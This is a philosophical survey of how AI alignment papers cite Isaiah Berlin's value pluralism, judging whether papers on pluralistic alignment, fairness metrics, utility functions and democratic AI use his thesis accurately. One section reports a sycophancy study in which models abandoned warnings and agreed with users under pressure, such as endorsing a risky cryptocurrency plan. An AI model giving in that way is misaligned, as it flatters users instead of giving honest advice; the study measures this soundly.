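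The encyclopedia describes Berlin's political pluralism as a version that rests on moral pluralism, a point the *Roadmap* leaves out. The lecture also bases the political view on the moral one. Berlin called pluralism truer because it recognises that human goals conflict. He thought people value the freedom to choose so highly because they face choices between ultimate ends, and that this freedom would lose its central importance if they could expect a perfect state in which those ends never conflicted. His claim about values is the reason for his political conclusion, so citing him only for the conclusion leaves out the more distinctive half of his argument.

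The omission is harder to notice because Berlin is cited alongside Rawls, who argued from reasonable disagreement and not from a theory of value. Since value pluralism is listed separately, a reader could easily conclude that Berlin's point was also about living with disagreement.

"Extolled the benefits" is also an awkward phrase to use about value pluralism, which is true or false whatever its benefits. Berlin admitted that monism had always been more satisfying, both intellectually and emotionally. But he would have had some sympathy with the *Roadmap*'s remark about modern societies. He allowed that his ideal might be only a late product of "our declining capitalist civilization", which earlier ages had not recognised and later ones might barely understand. He did not think this was a reason to abandon it.

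Sorensen and colleagues could remove the citation of Berlin without changing their argument. Tocqueville and Rawls would still support the same sentence, and they do not mention Berlin in their other four arguments. None of their definitions of the three targets depends on Berlin's thesis.

Judged by what the paper cites Berlin for, this is roughly a disagreement use, not a thesis use. The label doesn't fit perfectly because the sentence describes him as praising political pluralism, not merely noticing that people differ. The citation is accurate, though limited, and does little harm because nothing later in the paper relies on it.

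The same paragraph contrasts pluralism with RLHF, which the philosopher John Tasioulas has described as "preference-based utilitarianism". Berlin's thesis could have supported this contrast, because he rejected utility as a common measure for values. For this point, Sorensen and colleagues cite only Tasioulas, who also co-authored *Value Kaleidoscope*.

### Is the paper without Berlin's name closer to him?

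*Value Kaleidoscope* is about values, and its dataset records how they conflict in particular situations. The *Roadmap* is mostly about answers and the people who would give them. Even when it recommends datasets of values, such as ValuePrism, it does so to test whether a model gives the full range of reasonable answers.

The two papers compare differently on incommensurability, the part of Berlin's thesis that is hardest for machine learning to accommodate. *Value Kaleidoscope* does not discuss it, even though it cites Chang's book on the subject. It also describes an optional way to add up Kaleido's entries into one verdict, without discussing whether values can be added.

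The *Roadmap* is more candid about the limitations of its proposals. One proposal is a benchmark that scores models on how well they can make different trade-offs between objectives. Each trade-off is expressed as a rule that combines several scores into one. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that such benchmarks, and most of machine learning, are incompatible with the view of many value pluralists that values are incommensurable and "cannot be traded off". They also concede that another proposal, which combines the ratings of a panel of people, "assumes commensurability".

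Sorensen and colleagues do not attribute to Berlin the view that values "cannot be traded off". They cite a different encyclopedia article, on incommensurable values. The phrase would be too strong to describe Berlin's view, since he accepted trade-offs and objected only to a general formula for them.

Their bibliography already included the better source for the limitation they describe. The pages they list for "Two Concepts of Liberty" include its final section, where Berlin rejects the assumption that all values can be graded on one scale. But they cite the lecture only in their argument about modern societies.

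## Which papers cite Berlin mainly for the fact that people disagree?

At least five papers cite Berlin to support arguments that depend only on the fact that people differ. Some describe his view of values correctly and then discuss what different groups believe. Two cite him alongside Rawls, as Sorensen and colleagues did in a list of theorists, and one cites him alongside the political theorist Hannah Arendt. A sixth is borderline.

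### Competing definitions of fairness

Developers often check a model's fairness with numerical metrics, and some common metrics are mathematically incompatible. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) argues that developers should keep the incompatible metrics instead of choosing one.

Suppose a lender's model flags borrowers who are likely to default. Half the borrowers in one group will default, and a fifth of those in another. The lender wants the model to be equally reliable for both groups, so that 80% of flagged borrowers really default and the model catches 80% of defaulters. An equation that Dai and Xiao quote then determines how many reliable borrowers the model wrongly flags:

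FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the share of reliable borrowers wrongly flagged, p is the group's default rate, PPV is the share of flagged borrowers who default, and FNR is the share of defaulters the model misses. The result is 20% for the first group and 5% for the second. The lender can make these rates equal only by giving up equality on another measure, unless prediction is perfect or the groups have the same default rate.

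Dai and Xiao cite Berlin for the view that "fundamental human values are inherently pluralistic and sometimes cannot be reconciled theoretically". This is accurate, and "sometimes" matches Berlin's remark to Parekh that only some values conflict. They also distinguish value pluralism from relativism. But just before citing him, they write that people's diverse values are "always inconsistent with each other", which he denied.

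They then move from values to people, treating each metric as the way some person or group understands fairness. They cite psychological research in which people from individualist cultures tended to favour equity, while people from collectivist cultures put more emphasis on equality and need. They conclude that a model for a mixed society should take several metrics into account, because dropping one would leave the people who hold that view of fairness underrepresented. The citation comes close to relying on Berlin's thesis, but the argument needs only the fact that people disagree, which a survey could support as well as Berlin does.

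The lending example is closer to Berlin than this argument is. A lender who cares about all three kinds of equality cannot have them all, even if nobody disagrees with her. But a monist could accept that and still say one compromise is best. Berlin's examples were also usually conflicts between different values. Dai and Xiao discuss such conflicts, including accuracy against privacy, but they apply Berlin to rival definitions of a single value.

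They consider the objection that diverse metrics might help without being inconsistent with each other. They concede the logical point and say they wish the metrics were consistent, but reply that "incommensurable values are ubiquitous" in social life, as if they had already established this. Their earlier discussion shows only that values can be incompatible and that groups differ, which leaves open whether the values have a common measure.

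This gap does little to weaken their practical advice, which is to set a tolerance for each metric and look for a model that meets them all. They report research on 18 real-world datasets in which allowing small disparities left many models approximately fair by several metrics. Berlin also thought people could soften collisions between values.

Their source for Berlin is a University of Texas web page, "Isaiah Berlin on pluralism", which reproduces part of his last essay. Citing his own words is better than citing someone else's summary. The extract explains why he thought values were objective and why he rejected relativism, but it is mostly about how one person can understand another who pursues different values. A reader who knew only this text could easily miss his argument against measuring all values on a single scale, which is in the 1958 lecture, and his emphasis on conflict within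 one person, which is clearest in his letters.

### Perspectives, nations and categories

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) write in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* that AI systems work in settings with "diverse, sometimes irreconcilable perspectives", and that some philosophers consider this plurality "a precondition of ethics itself". They cite Arendt's *The Human Condition* and Berlin's "Two Concepts of Liberty" for this view.

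The claim fits Arendt better, though she was writing mainly about politics. She used "plurality" to mean that many distinct people share the world, and she thought political life depended on it. Berlin's closest claim is that the freedom to choose matters so much because ultimate ends conflict. That claim is about ends and would apply even to a single person. He also didn't suggest that ethics requires people to have different perspectives.

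Libert and colleagues tested whether a model's decisions are consistent enough for it to follow any moral standard. They gave nine models three dilemmas, including one in which an agent detects a chemical leak but has been told to wait for legal review. They varied the wording and the stakes, and ran each ambiguous version 100 times. At one level of stakes, rewording alone changed the rate at which a model chose a given action by 99 percentage points.

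The argument depends only on the premise that different users may want different standards, and the test doesn't require even that, since a utilitarian who believed in one correct standard would also object to a model that changed its decision with the wording. The paper's abstract says that "under value pluralism there is no correct target", which goes further than Berlin did. He thought people could reason about particular cases, and he refused to compromise on slavery or torture for pleasure.

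One of the paper's measures fits awkwardly with pluralism. Its decisiveness score is 1 − 4p(1 − p), averaged over the levels of stakes, where p is how often the model takes the action. A model that takes the action 60% of the time, to match a population split 60 to 40, would score 0.04 out of 1. Berlin wrote that people sometimes have to "plump" for one side, but he didn't say that they must always plump for the same one. Predictability is still a sensible requirement for an agent in charge of a chemical plant.

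Berlin would have been more useful elsewhere in the paper, where the researchers check that a model does not switch back and forth as the stakes rise. They vary only one thing at a time, such as the size of the spill, to avoid trade-offs between considerations "whose exchange rates are themselves normatively contested", and they cite the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson for this. This design addresses the possibility that the considerations have no common measure, though "contested" could also mean only that people disagree about the rate.

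An earlier paper, *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (Johnson, Panai and colleagues, 2022), relies on an opinion survey. The researchers gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, texts expressing values from several countries and asked it to summarise them. One text was an Australian law that makes gun ownership conditional on public safety, and GPT-3's summary included a warning about "the end of the right to self-defense". The researchers compared such changes with the World Values Survey, which covers attitudes in 120 countries, and concluded that some of the summaries moved towards dominant American values.

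Johnson and colleagues cite Berlin and Galston for value pluralism as "a political standpoint" concerned with liberalism and individual freedom. They then set this aside and adopt "moral value pluralism", which they say recognises "many diverse and irreducible values" and favours including diverse groups. Berlin himself believed that values are diverse and irreducible, yet they associate him with the kind of pluralism they set aside. The *Roadmap* later classified him in much the same way. Their argument does not need Berlin's moral theory, because the survey shows how values differ between countries.

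*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) is the borderline case. Mushkani cites Berlin's view that human goods "may be real and legitimate while remaining incompatible", and adds that machine learning often requires a common measure, in the form of labels, rankings or scores. This uses Berlin's thesis accurately, but the paper is mainly about who decides what those labels mean and whether the people affected can challenge them.

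One of its examples is a project to generate images of inclusive public spaces. Participants from 30 community organisations proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety and comfort. The project then collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images and used majority voting to turn judgments on several criteria into single preferences. Many comparisons in a later evaluation were neutral, and Mushkani points out that a neutral answer might reflect a balanced trade-off, disagreement or an unclear image.

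Berlin's thesis would help explain why a balanced trade-off matters even when only one person is judging. Mushkani's remedy is to let the people affected revise the categories and appeal decisions, and the fact that people understand a street differently is enough to justify that. A monist could support the remedy too, since people who use a street may know things about it that a developer doesn't.

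The same move from values to people appears in research that examines theories of value. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that most did not define values. They introduce pluralism as the view that several things, such as love, knowledge and justice, are good in themselves, but then write that pluralism recognises values as "culturally relative". Berlin agreed that several things are good in themselves, but he spent years resisting the idea that pluralism treats values as culturally relative.

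### Two papers that join Berlin to Rawls

*LLMs grasp morality in concept* (Pock, Ye and Moore, 2023) cites Berlin and Rawls together for the "metaethical maxim" that "a unitary conception of value is unattainable". Ye and Moore also co-wrote the *Roadmap*, published a few months later.

Pock and colleagues derive the maxim from a theory of meaning. They think a value such as fairness is a "social object" whose meaning is everything people have associated with it over its history. Because those people had different experiences and interests, no single coherent account can capture it. A language model trained on a huge amount of text learns these associations, so in their view it already grasps morality "in concept" before any alignment training. They argue that alignment then removes much of this variety and leaves the preferences of the people who carried it out.

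They distinguish "pluralism in content", which recognises several values and treats each as having one coherent meaning, from "pluralism in concept", which treats even a single value as having many meanings. They prefer pluralism in concept.

Berlin's position is closer to the first. His argument that full liberty rules out full equality only works if "liberty" and "equality" each keep a reasonably stable meaning. He knew that values have histories, and the 1958 lecture traces two ideas of liberty, but he distinguished them partly to stop people from passing off one as the other. The maxim is an acceptable report of Berlin's view if it means that values do not form one harmonious system, but a doubtful one if it means that no single value has a coherent meaning.

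They cite Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, not *Political Liberalism*. This is an odd choice, because in the earlier book Rawls assumed a shared comprehensive doctrine. He also gave basic liberties a general priority over social and economic equality, the kind of fixed ordering that Berlin and Williams rejected.

The argument would hold without either name. Pock and colleagues conclude that AI systems should model the diversity of human thought, based on the theory of meaning and the observation that people's values "differ from person to person". A history of how people have used the word "fairness" would support their theory more than Berlin's thesis does, though an opinion poll alone would not establish it.

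In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) say that Berlin, Williams and the later Rawls converge on the idea that "genuine value-conflict deserves to be *visible* in deliberation, not smoothed over".

Berlin's work supports this well, because he refused to redefine liberty in a way that would hide a loss of it. But Vishwarupe and colleagues also describe pluralism as "a property of how disagreement is handled between interlocutors". That is much narrower than Berlin's subject, which included conflict within one person.

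The claim is harder to defend for Rawls. He wanted citizens to accept that they would go on disagreeing about religion and philosophy. But when they argued about basic political questions, he asked them to give reasons that others could accept, rather than rely only on their own comprehensive doctrines. He deliberately kept some deep disagreements out of political argument this way. He did not want citizens to pretend to agree, but making their disagreements visible was hardly his main aim.

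Vishwarupe and colleagues study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever is using it. A model can give many views across conversations while telling each user what that user already believes. To measure sycophancy, they wrote conversations in which a user states a view and then insists on it without offering new evidence. In one, the user plans to put an emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency. The model warns against the plan, then gives in when the user complains that the model is too cautious.

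Their score for each reply to such pressure is the product of three numbers. The first is 1 if the reply states that its perspective is partial, and the second is 1 if it mentions an opposing view or contrary evidence. The third ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model keeps its position and gives reasons, or changes it because of a new argument or a value it had not considered. A reply that gives in to the pressure scores 0.

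Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73% of 198 conversations and had an average score of 0.21. GPT-4o did so in 81% of 100 conversations and averaged 0.14. Both models are now old, and the researchers present the study as an illustration. Coders had to count ambiguous changes of position as giving in, so the true rate of principled changes may be higher than the 18% reported for Claude. The researchers call that figure an upper bound, but it seems to be a lower bound.

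The score does not depend on Berlin's thesis. A third of the conversations involve broadly incorrect claims, including the claim that vaccines cause autism, and a monist would want a model to resist those as much as a pluralist would. Claude scored highest on disputed factual questions (0.34) and lowest on personal relationships (0.14).

The test also cannot score the case that mattered most to Berlin, in which someone torn between honesty and kindness asks for help and never presses the model to agree with her. The researchers acknowledge that they are measuring only a precondition for pluralism, and for that purpose the fact that people disagree is enough.

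### What is lost when Berlin and Rawls make one point?

Citing Berlin and Rawls for the same point blurs Larmore's distinction between value pluralism and reasonable disagreement. It can make Berlin's theory look as uncontroversial as the fact that people disagree, or make Rawls look committed to Berlin's theory, which he tried not to rely on.

The distinction affects what a model should say. Suppose a woman decides to move her father into a care home against his wishes, because he is no longer safe alone. Everyone she consults agrees with her. A model that looks only for disagreement would have nothing to add. On Berlin's view, the decision may be right, but her father still loses some liberty, and an honest adviser could say so.

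The difference between disagreement among people and conflict among values also affects what would count as a solution. If the problem is that people disagree, a fair vote or an acceptable compromise may settle it. Berlin could support the same vote, but he would deny that it showed the losing value to be worth less, or that the same value should lose next time. The argument that no single score can rank every outcome, which *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes, depends on Berlin's thesis about values, and adding Rawls does not strengthen it.

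A paper can briefly distinguish Berlin's pluralism from the fact that people disagree. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) uses Berlin for the claim that objective values conflict and Rawls for reflective equilibrium, a method of reasoning in which people adjust their principles and judgments until the two fit together. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) is about differences in what people and institutions notice as errors, and says in one sentence that its pluralism is not Berlin's "as such".

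Citing Berlin and Rawls together is still defensible. Two philosophers can support the same practical conclusion for different reasons, and a short technical paper does not have to choose between them. Rawls himself hoped that citizens with different moral outlooks would support the same political principles, each for their own reasons.

In the earlier example, 100 raters split 60 to 40 for liberty over equality. Rawls gives a developer a reason not to discard the minority's answer, because the 40 may be reasonable people. Berlin gives another, because equality remains a real value even when most raters prefer liberty. An argument that concludes only that developers should not average these views away can rely on what Rawls and Berlin agree on.

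Rawls may give enough reason to respect disagreement without Berlin. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) draws on Rawls to argue that even someone who had discovered the true morality probably could not persuade everyone by evidence and reason alone. Designing AI around that morality would therefore impose it on people who reject it. This argument works whether values are one or many, so it is a safer basis for respecting disagreement than Berlin's more controversial thesis that they are many.

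The defence works only for conclusions that both Berlin and Rawls would accept. These include "do not average views away" and probably "do not let a model flatter every user", but not the claim that no correct moral standard exists, which neither held. If all 100 raters preferred the liberty reply, Berlin's thesis might still give a developer a reason to mention equality, but Rawls's point about disagreement would not.

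## Which papers use his thesis of objective, incommensurable values, and how accurately?

Two papers build their arguments on Berlin's claim that values have no common measure. Austin Spizzirri's *The Specification Trap* (posted December 2025, revised April 2026) concludes that no fixed formula can represent human values. David Doron Yaacov's *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) accepts Berlin's claim but designs a system that weighs values.

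### Spizzirri's argument against utility functions

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, so that a system can aim for the outcome with the highest one. Spizzirri argues from Berlin that no such function could fully represent what people value. The argument has four steps:

1. Liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values are often incommensurable, so no single scale ranks them.
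2. A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes. For any outcomes x and y, either u(x) > u(y), or u(y) > u(x), or the two are equal.
3. Value pluralism denies that such a ranking exists, so no consistent utility function can represent human values completely.
4. Developers can keep several objectives separate, but this only postpones the problem, because the system still has to act.

The fourth step concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option beats on every objective at once. Suppose a content moderation system is meant to protect free expression and users' safety. Leaving a post up is better for expression and deleting it is better for safety, so both options are on the frontier, but the system can only do one. According to Spizzirri, it must then apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or refer the decision to a person, and people cannot check every decision.

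Spizzirri's argument relies on Berlin's thesis, which an opinion poll could not replace. Spizzirri holds that values themselves lack a common measure, so more data about people's preferences would not provide one. The same point counts against assistance games, a method in which an AI system tries to learn a person's unknown utility function. The method allows for uncertainty about which utility function the person has, but it assumes that she has one.

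Spizzirri is less careful about RLHF. He objects that developers pool ratings from people with different values, and that majority voting forces incommensurable values onto one scale. But a majority vote only counts how many people prefer each answer, which doesn't require putting their values on a scale. Berlin's thesis would support a different objection, that even a single rater torn between honesty and kindness has to pick one answer, and the reward model then turns that choice into a score.

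Pluralism is also only one of three parts of the "trap". The second is the is-ought gap, which means that facts about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose. The third, which Spizzirri calls the extended frame problem, is that an AI system changes the world it acts in, so values written down earlier stop fitting. Spizzirri argues that the known remedies for each problem run into the other two. For example, a developer who keeps several objectives separate must decide how much each one matters, and cannot settle that with data about people's choices.

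### Does a lack of common measure rule out a ranking?

The first step describes Berlin well. "Often" is slightly stronger than Berlin's "not all of them commensurable", but the values on Spizzirri's list are mostly Berlin's usual examples. Crowder similarly says that each basic good has a value "untranslatable into any other terms".

The argument has a gap at its third step. Berlin's thesis is about values, while a utility function ranks outcomes. Someone could compare outcomes one pair at a time, using her judgement about each, without a scale that measures both liberty and equality. If her verdicts cover every pair and are never circular, any finite list of outcomes can be numbered to match them. Suppose she prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 record her ranking, and so do 90, 5 and 4, but neither set measures an amount of anything.

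Smart and colleagues associate monism about value with economic utility and rational choice theory. The association makes historical sense, but a pluralist can also have a complete ranking. This is easy to miss because "utility" can mean either happiness, which utilitarians use as a common measure of value, or just a way of writing down a ranking.

To close the gap, Spizzirri needs a further premise, that some pairs of outcomes cannot be ranked at all, even by good judgement. Berlin offers some support for this. He wrote in the 1958 lecture that "clear cut and certain answers" are impossible in principle, even in "an ideal world of wholly good and rational men". He also told Richardson that people sometimes just have to "plump". But the lack of a certain answer does not mean there is no answer, and in 1994 he and Williams insisted that people can often reason their way to one. Spizzirri does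 not discuss these passages, and cites the whole of *Four Essays on Liberty* without quoting from it.

Spizzirri also warns that a system might switch between rankings in different contexts and so violate transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. But switching rankings between contexts need not violate this rule. A government that puts equality first in a famine and liberty first in a good year has not contradicted itself, because its options in a famine are different from its options in a good year.

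I think the argument against utility functions is therefore incomplete, though not obviously wrong.

 Berlin's thesis makes it more plausible that some outcomes cannot be ranked, but it does not show that there are any.

### Are there "no correct weights"?

Spizzirri sums up Berlin's deepest point as the claim that "there are no correct weights". This is a fair summary if it means weights that someone fixes in advance. The usual method in machine learning is to multiply each objective's score by a weight and add the results:

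U = w₁ × expression + w₂ × safety

Suppose leaving a post up gains 4 points for expression and loses 5 for safety, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The total is 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4, so the post stays up. So does every other post with those scores, whether it is a witness's video of police violence or a dangerous prank. Berlin thought the balance depends on the situation. A developer could add a third score for news value, but on Berlin's view no list of scores and weights will get every case right.

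The summary goes too far if it means that no balance is ever better than another. Berlin wrote that liberty "must be weighed against the claims of many other values", and he and Williams rejected only a common currency for comparing values and a general procedure for ranking them. They defended reasoned judgement about the case at hand, which Spizzirri's three ways of choosing from the frontier leave out. If a judge puts mercy before strict justice in one trial, an economist can calculate weights that would have produced the same verdict, but the judge may not have used those weights, and they may not suit the next trial.

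Spizzirri returns to this kind of judgement later in the paper, when describing an "open" system that could revise its aims and concepts as it acts. Such a system would still have to choose when values conflict, but its choices would be "contextual and revisable rather than globally fixed". This is very close to Berlin's remark that priorities are "never final and absolute".

It is also an important concession. If an open system may choose between incommensurable values case by case, then the problem is fixing the method of choice for good, not having to choose. Berlin supports this narrower conclusion well, and it matters most to Spizzirri, whose main target is specifications that nobody can revise. The conclusion does not depend on the stronger claim that no utility function exists.

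Eckersley (2019) made an earlier case against utility functions in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, using theorems from ethics which appear to show that any formal definition of a good outcome for a population violates some strong moral intuition. Eckersley concluded that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not use objective functions in the strict mathematical sense. Theorems have the advantage of explicit premises, but a monist can avoid the conclusion by giving up one of the intuitions. Something like Berlin's thesis would be needed to show that this loses anything real.

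### Does Spizzirri keep Berlin's objectivity?

Spizzirri keeps only part of Berlin's thesis, treating conflicts between values as genuine but not mentioning that Berlin called values objective. The paper discusses moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, only as an objection, and Spizzirri says the argument does not require it. An open system would instead stay in touch with the "ongoing human social practice of moral reasoning".

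This is a fair reading, since Berlin told Parekh he was not an objective realist about values. But the paper leaves out the limit that objectivity places on values. For Berlin, a value must be something other people can understand as a human end, and there is a minimum of shared values "without which societies could scarcely survive".

That limit would be useful to Spizzirri, because the values of an open system keep changing. The paper acknowledges that they might drift away from human values, but it does not settle how to tell drift from healthy development. Berlin offers a partial test: people must still be able to see the point of the new values, and those values must respect the shared minimum. This test would be hard to automate, but it would rule out some changes.

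### Can a pluralist decide on points?

Yaacov describes Berlin's thesis more fully, saying that basic values are objectively significant and often conflict, that "no common metric exists for comparing them", and that Berlin was nevertheless not a relativist. Only the phrase "moral reality" is doubtful, because it sounds more realist than Berlin's letters. Yaacov also correctly says that Berlin gave no method for resolving conflicts, although Berlin did give some general advice, such as avoiding extremes of suffering.

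Yaacov then sketches a system, which nobody has built, with a universal layer and a local one. Developers would train the universal layer on moral philosophy that rejects relativism, and on cases where a respectable theory gives a terrible answer, such as killing one person to give their organs to five others. The local layer would learn from a community's choices how the community weighs different considerations. For example, people in a low-crime society might put privacy before security, while people in a high-crime one might accept less privacy.

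When there is a conflict, the system first looks for a way to satisfy everyone. If one patient wants a breeze and another is sensitive to cold, a robot nurse can put a quiet fan beside the first instead of opening the window. The system can also look for a compromise, or compensate whoever loses out. If none of this works, it chooses the action with the strongest overall set of reasons, a judgement Yaacov describes as "not a knockout but a decision on points". It may then owe the losing side an apology or some other repair.

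Taken literally, this contradicts Yaacov's account of Berlin. Boxing judges can add up points because they score every round on the same scale, and Yaacov has just said that values have no such scale.

On a more charitable reading, "points" is a metaphor for judgement, and Berlin used the metaphor of weighing too. A doctor can judge that a patient's pain matters more than a small risk without discovering an exchange rate between them. Yaacov thinks that the weight of a reason depends on its context, and that several different decisions may be reasonable. The paper also criticises another system for relying on weights it learned earlier, because further thought can change our view of what is at stake.

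The design does not always follow this reading. The local layer also learns its weights from past choices, so it could easily repeat the fault Yaacov finds in the other system. Yaacov also proposes a second, faster model that imitates the first one's decisions but cannot justify them, which is closer to applying a fixed rule than to judging the case at hand.

Compensation is harder to reconcile with Berlin than the points are. Yaacov says that in some conflicts a reparative act "fully offsets the loss and eliminates the conflict". A payment might fully offset the loss of a fence, but saying that it fully offsets a loss of liberty seems to require the common measure that Berlin denied. Yaacov accepts that in real dilemmas compensation leaves some of the harm in place, so the disagreement is about how many conflicts are real dilemmas.

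Berlin's work supports the two layers themselves better than Yaacov realises. Yaacov cites only the 1958 lecture, but in the Turin address Berlin said that decisions are not purely subjective, because they are "dictated by the forms of life of the society to which one belongs". He added that this society shares values with most of mankind, so his account roughly matches a local layer inside a universal one.

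However, Yaacov's universal layer is stricter than Berlin's limits. It would exclude the view that it is wrong to sacrifice one person even to save a million. Yaacov may be right to reject that view, but it is intelligible and unlike the practices, such as slavery, on which Berlin refused to compromise. In Turin, Berlin asked whether a man should resist a monstrous tyranny at the cost of his parents' or children's lives, and he did not say that either answer was outside morality.

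Overall, Yaacov uses Berlin's thesis accurately. The design is defensible if the weights record judgements that the system can reconsider. But if the system simply adds up learned weights and acts on the total, it is using the kind of formula that Berlin rejected.

### Who defines the categories?

Mushkani also begins with Berlin but focuses on who decides what labels such as "safe" mean. Mushkani warns of "ontological flattening", in which developers turn a contested idea into a fixed label that the people affected cannot challenge.

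One of the paper's cases is a model that predicts how inclusive a street is. Twelve people rated 60 locations on 20 streets, and the researchers applied the trained model to about 45,000 street images. Participants had linked inclusivity to qualities such as acceptance and belonging, which photographs show poorly, so the model could give high scores to streets that merely look attractive.

Berlin had some sympathy with this worry about labels. He wrote in the 1958 lecture, "The attempt to make the vocabulary of politics too precise may render it useless." But he added that loosening words more than necessary does not help.

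Mushkani's remedy is to give affected people more control over the categories. This may well be fair, but it does not by itself preserve plural values. In the lecture, Berlin also distinguished who governs from how far anyone may interfere with a person's life, and argued that a good answer to the first question does not guarantee a good answer to the second. Similarly, residents could take full control of a street model and still choose a single score that hides the conflict between safety and freedom.

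### A pluralism that is not Berlin's

Toru Takahashi's *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) is right to distinguish its pluralism from Berlin's, because its own is mainly about what people notice. One person may see a safety risk in a policy where another sees a threat to civil rights. Takahashi thinks a society needs both people because each catches errors that the other misses.

An AI system should therefore translate between such viewpoints and show what each translation loses. As a first approximation, Takahashi measures the loss by subtracting how much the translated version tells us about the original concern from how much the original version did:

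loss = I(original; concern) − I(translation; concern)

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a resident's account of a closing fishery carries 5 bits of information about her concern and an official summary carries 3, the translation has lost 2 bits. Takahashi concedes that a single number cannot capture everything, including some losses of cultural meaning.

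This is close to incommensurability, and Takahashi comes closer elsewhere, arguing that GDP growth is not on the same scale as the loss of meaning when a policy destroys a traditional livelihood. But Takahashi's main objection to optimising society by a single standard is that doing so would hide errors. Berlin's objection would apply even if nobody made errors, because wholly rational people with wholly clear ideas would still have to give up some liberty for equality.

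### Other arguments that need values to conflict

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) relies on conflict between values but does not use Berlin. It takes its account of value pluralism largely from behavioural science, and models one person with several priorities. It studies a problem that arises when researchers ask about single cases to learn what general rule someone wants.

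Suppose a woman wants a rule for allocating kidneys that saves as many years of life as possible but also gives older patients a fair chance. If she had to choose between a patient of 30 and one of 70, she might pick the younger patient every time, yet she would reject a rule that never helped anyone over 70. Her choices between pairs of patients therefore hide one of her two priorities. This argument depends on conflict within a person, which Berlin treated as central, so a survey showing that people disagree with each other would not be enough. The argument does not require incommensurability, because in the model she can combine her priorities into a choice.

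*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, comes closer to the thesis. It distinguishes the fact that people hold different beliefs about values from the claim that values themselves are incommensurable, and uses the second to argue that no formal specification could be complete. For this claim it cites the philosopher William MacAskill. It also calls values "indeterminately varied", while Berlin thought their number was finite.

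### What happened to the perfect society?

Berlin also concluded that a perfect society is incoherent, and this remained important to him until the end of his life. In *A Philosophical Self-Portrait* (1996), he wrote that a world combining all the ultimate values "cannot be conceived, let alone exist". No paper in the sample clearly uses this conclusion, although several come near it.

It would count against the hope that a good enough specification of human values could satisfy all of them at once. It would not refute the use of utility functions, since a system can look for the best available outcome without supposing that any outcome is perfect. Berlin also said in the Turin address that if everyone accepted the same goals, "problems can only be of means, all soluble by technological methods". He thought people in such a society would no longer use their moral imagination.

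The most surprising omission is in *The Specification Trap*, which does not mention that Berlin anticipated its third problem. Spizzirri illustrates the problem with an assistant that must get users' consent before it acts. If users come to trust the assistant as a friend, they may approve things they would otherwise refuse, and the original definition of consent no longer protects them. Spizzirri develops this idea from the work of the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes and the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

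Berlin made a similar point in Turin, as a practical objection to the perfect state. He said that every solution creates a new situation with new needs, and "We cannot legislate for the unknown consequences of consequences of consequences." In the 1958 lecture, he wrote that any inflexible standard will meet "some unforeseen and unforeseeable human development, which it will not fit". Spizzirri makes nearly the same argument against closed specifications, but the paper uses Berlin only for incommensurability.

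Takahashi criticises people who treat one philosophy of history as uniquely correct. Berlin often criticised them too, but Takahashi relies on Karl Popper and Friedrich Hayek. Mushkani recommends "provisional consensus", in which institutions make decisions but record dissent and allow revision. Berlin would probably have approved, though Mushkani's reasons concern fair procedure rather than Berlin's view that the idea of perfection is incoherent.

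*Positive Alignment* (2026), which is about designing AI to help people flourish, also comes close to Berlin's thesis. It says that AI systems should reason about trade-offs among several conceptions of the good and not "converge on a single normative ideal". But it cites Berlin, along with Charles Taylor and Martha Nussbaum, for the observation that concepts such as autonomy and happiness mean different things in different societies. Those meanings could differ even if one ideal were right, whereas Berlin argued that no single ideal could include everything of value.

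## What do democratic AI and other papers that leave Berlin out rely on instead?

Democratic AI is research that uses ordinary people's votes, ratings or opinions to decide what an AI system should do. Three of its main works do not cite Berlin. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) trained a system to divide money in a way that players would vote for. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) trained a language model to write statements that small groups could accept. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on principles that a sample of Americans proposed and voted on.

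These three papers rely on economics and on theories of voting and public deliberation instead of Berlin. All three cite Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, which draws on Rawls and also leaves Berlin out. The finding that Berlin is left out does not cover the paper on the Habermas Machine, a later system for writing group statements, or the papers by Conitzer and colleagues (2024) on social choice and Ovadya and colleagues (2025) on democratic AI. Any of these may cite Berlin.

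Researchers can find out which rule most people prefer by asking them, without a theory of value, so leaving Berlin out is not a fault in itself. But a method that starts from votes and ratings can easily miss a conflict between values that everyone shares.

### Fair procedures in place of a theory of value

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* compares six things that an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. Revealed preferences are the ones people show through their choices, and Gabriel gives three reasons for not relying on them alone. People sometimes choose things that harm them. Some of their preferences are about controlling or hurting others. And people who have had few opportunities may learn to want less than they deserve.

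Gabriel favours aligning AI with values, but adds that in practice a system can only follow people's beliefs about value. The argument therefore doesn't depend on whether any values are objective. Gabriel calls the problem "political not metaphysical", a phrase from Rawls.

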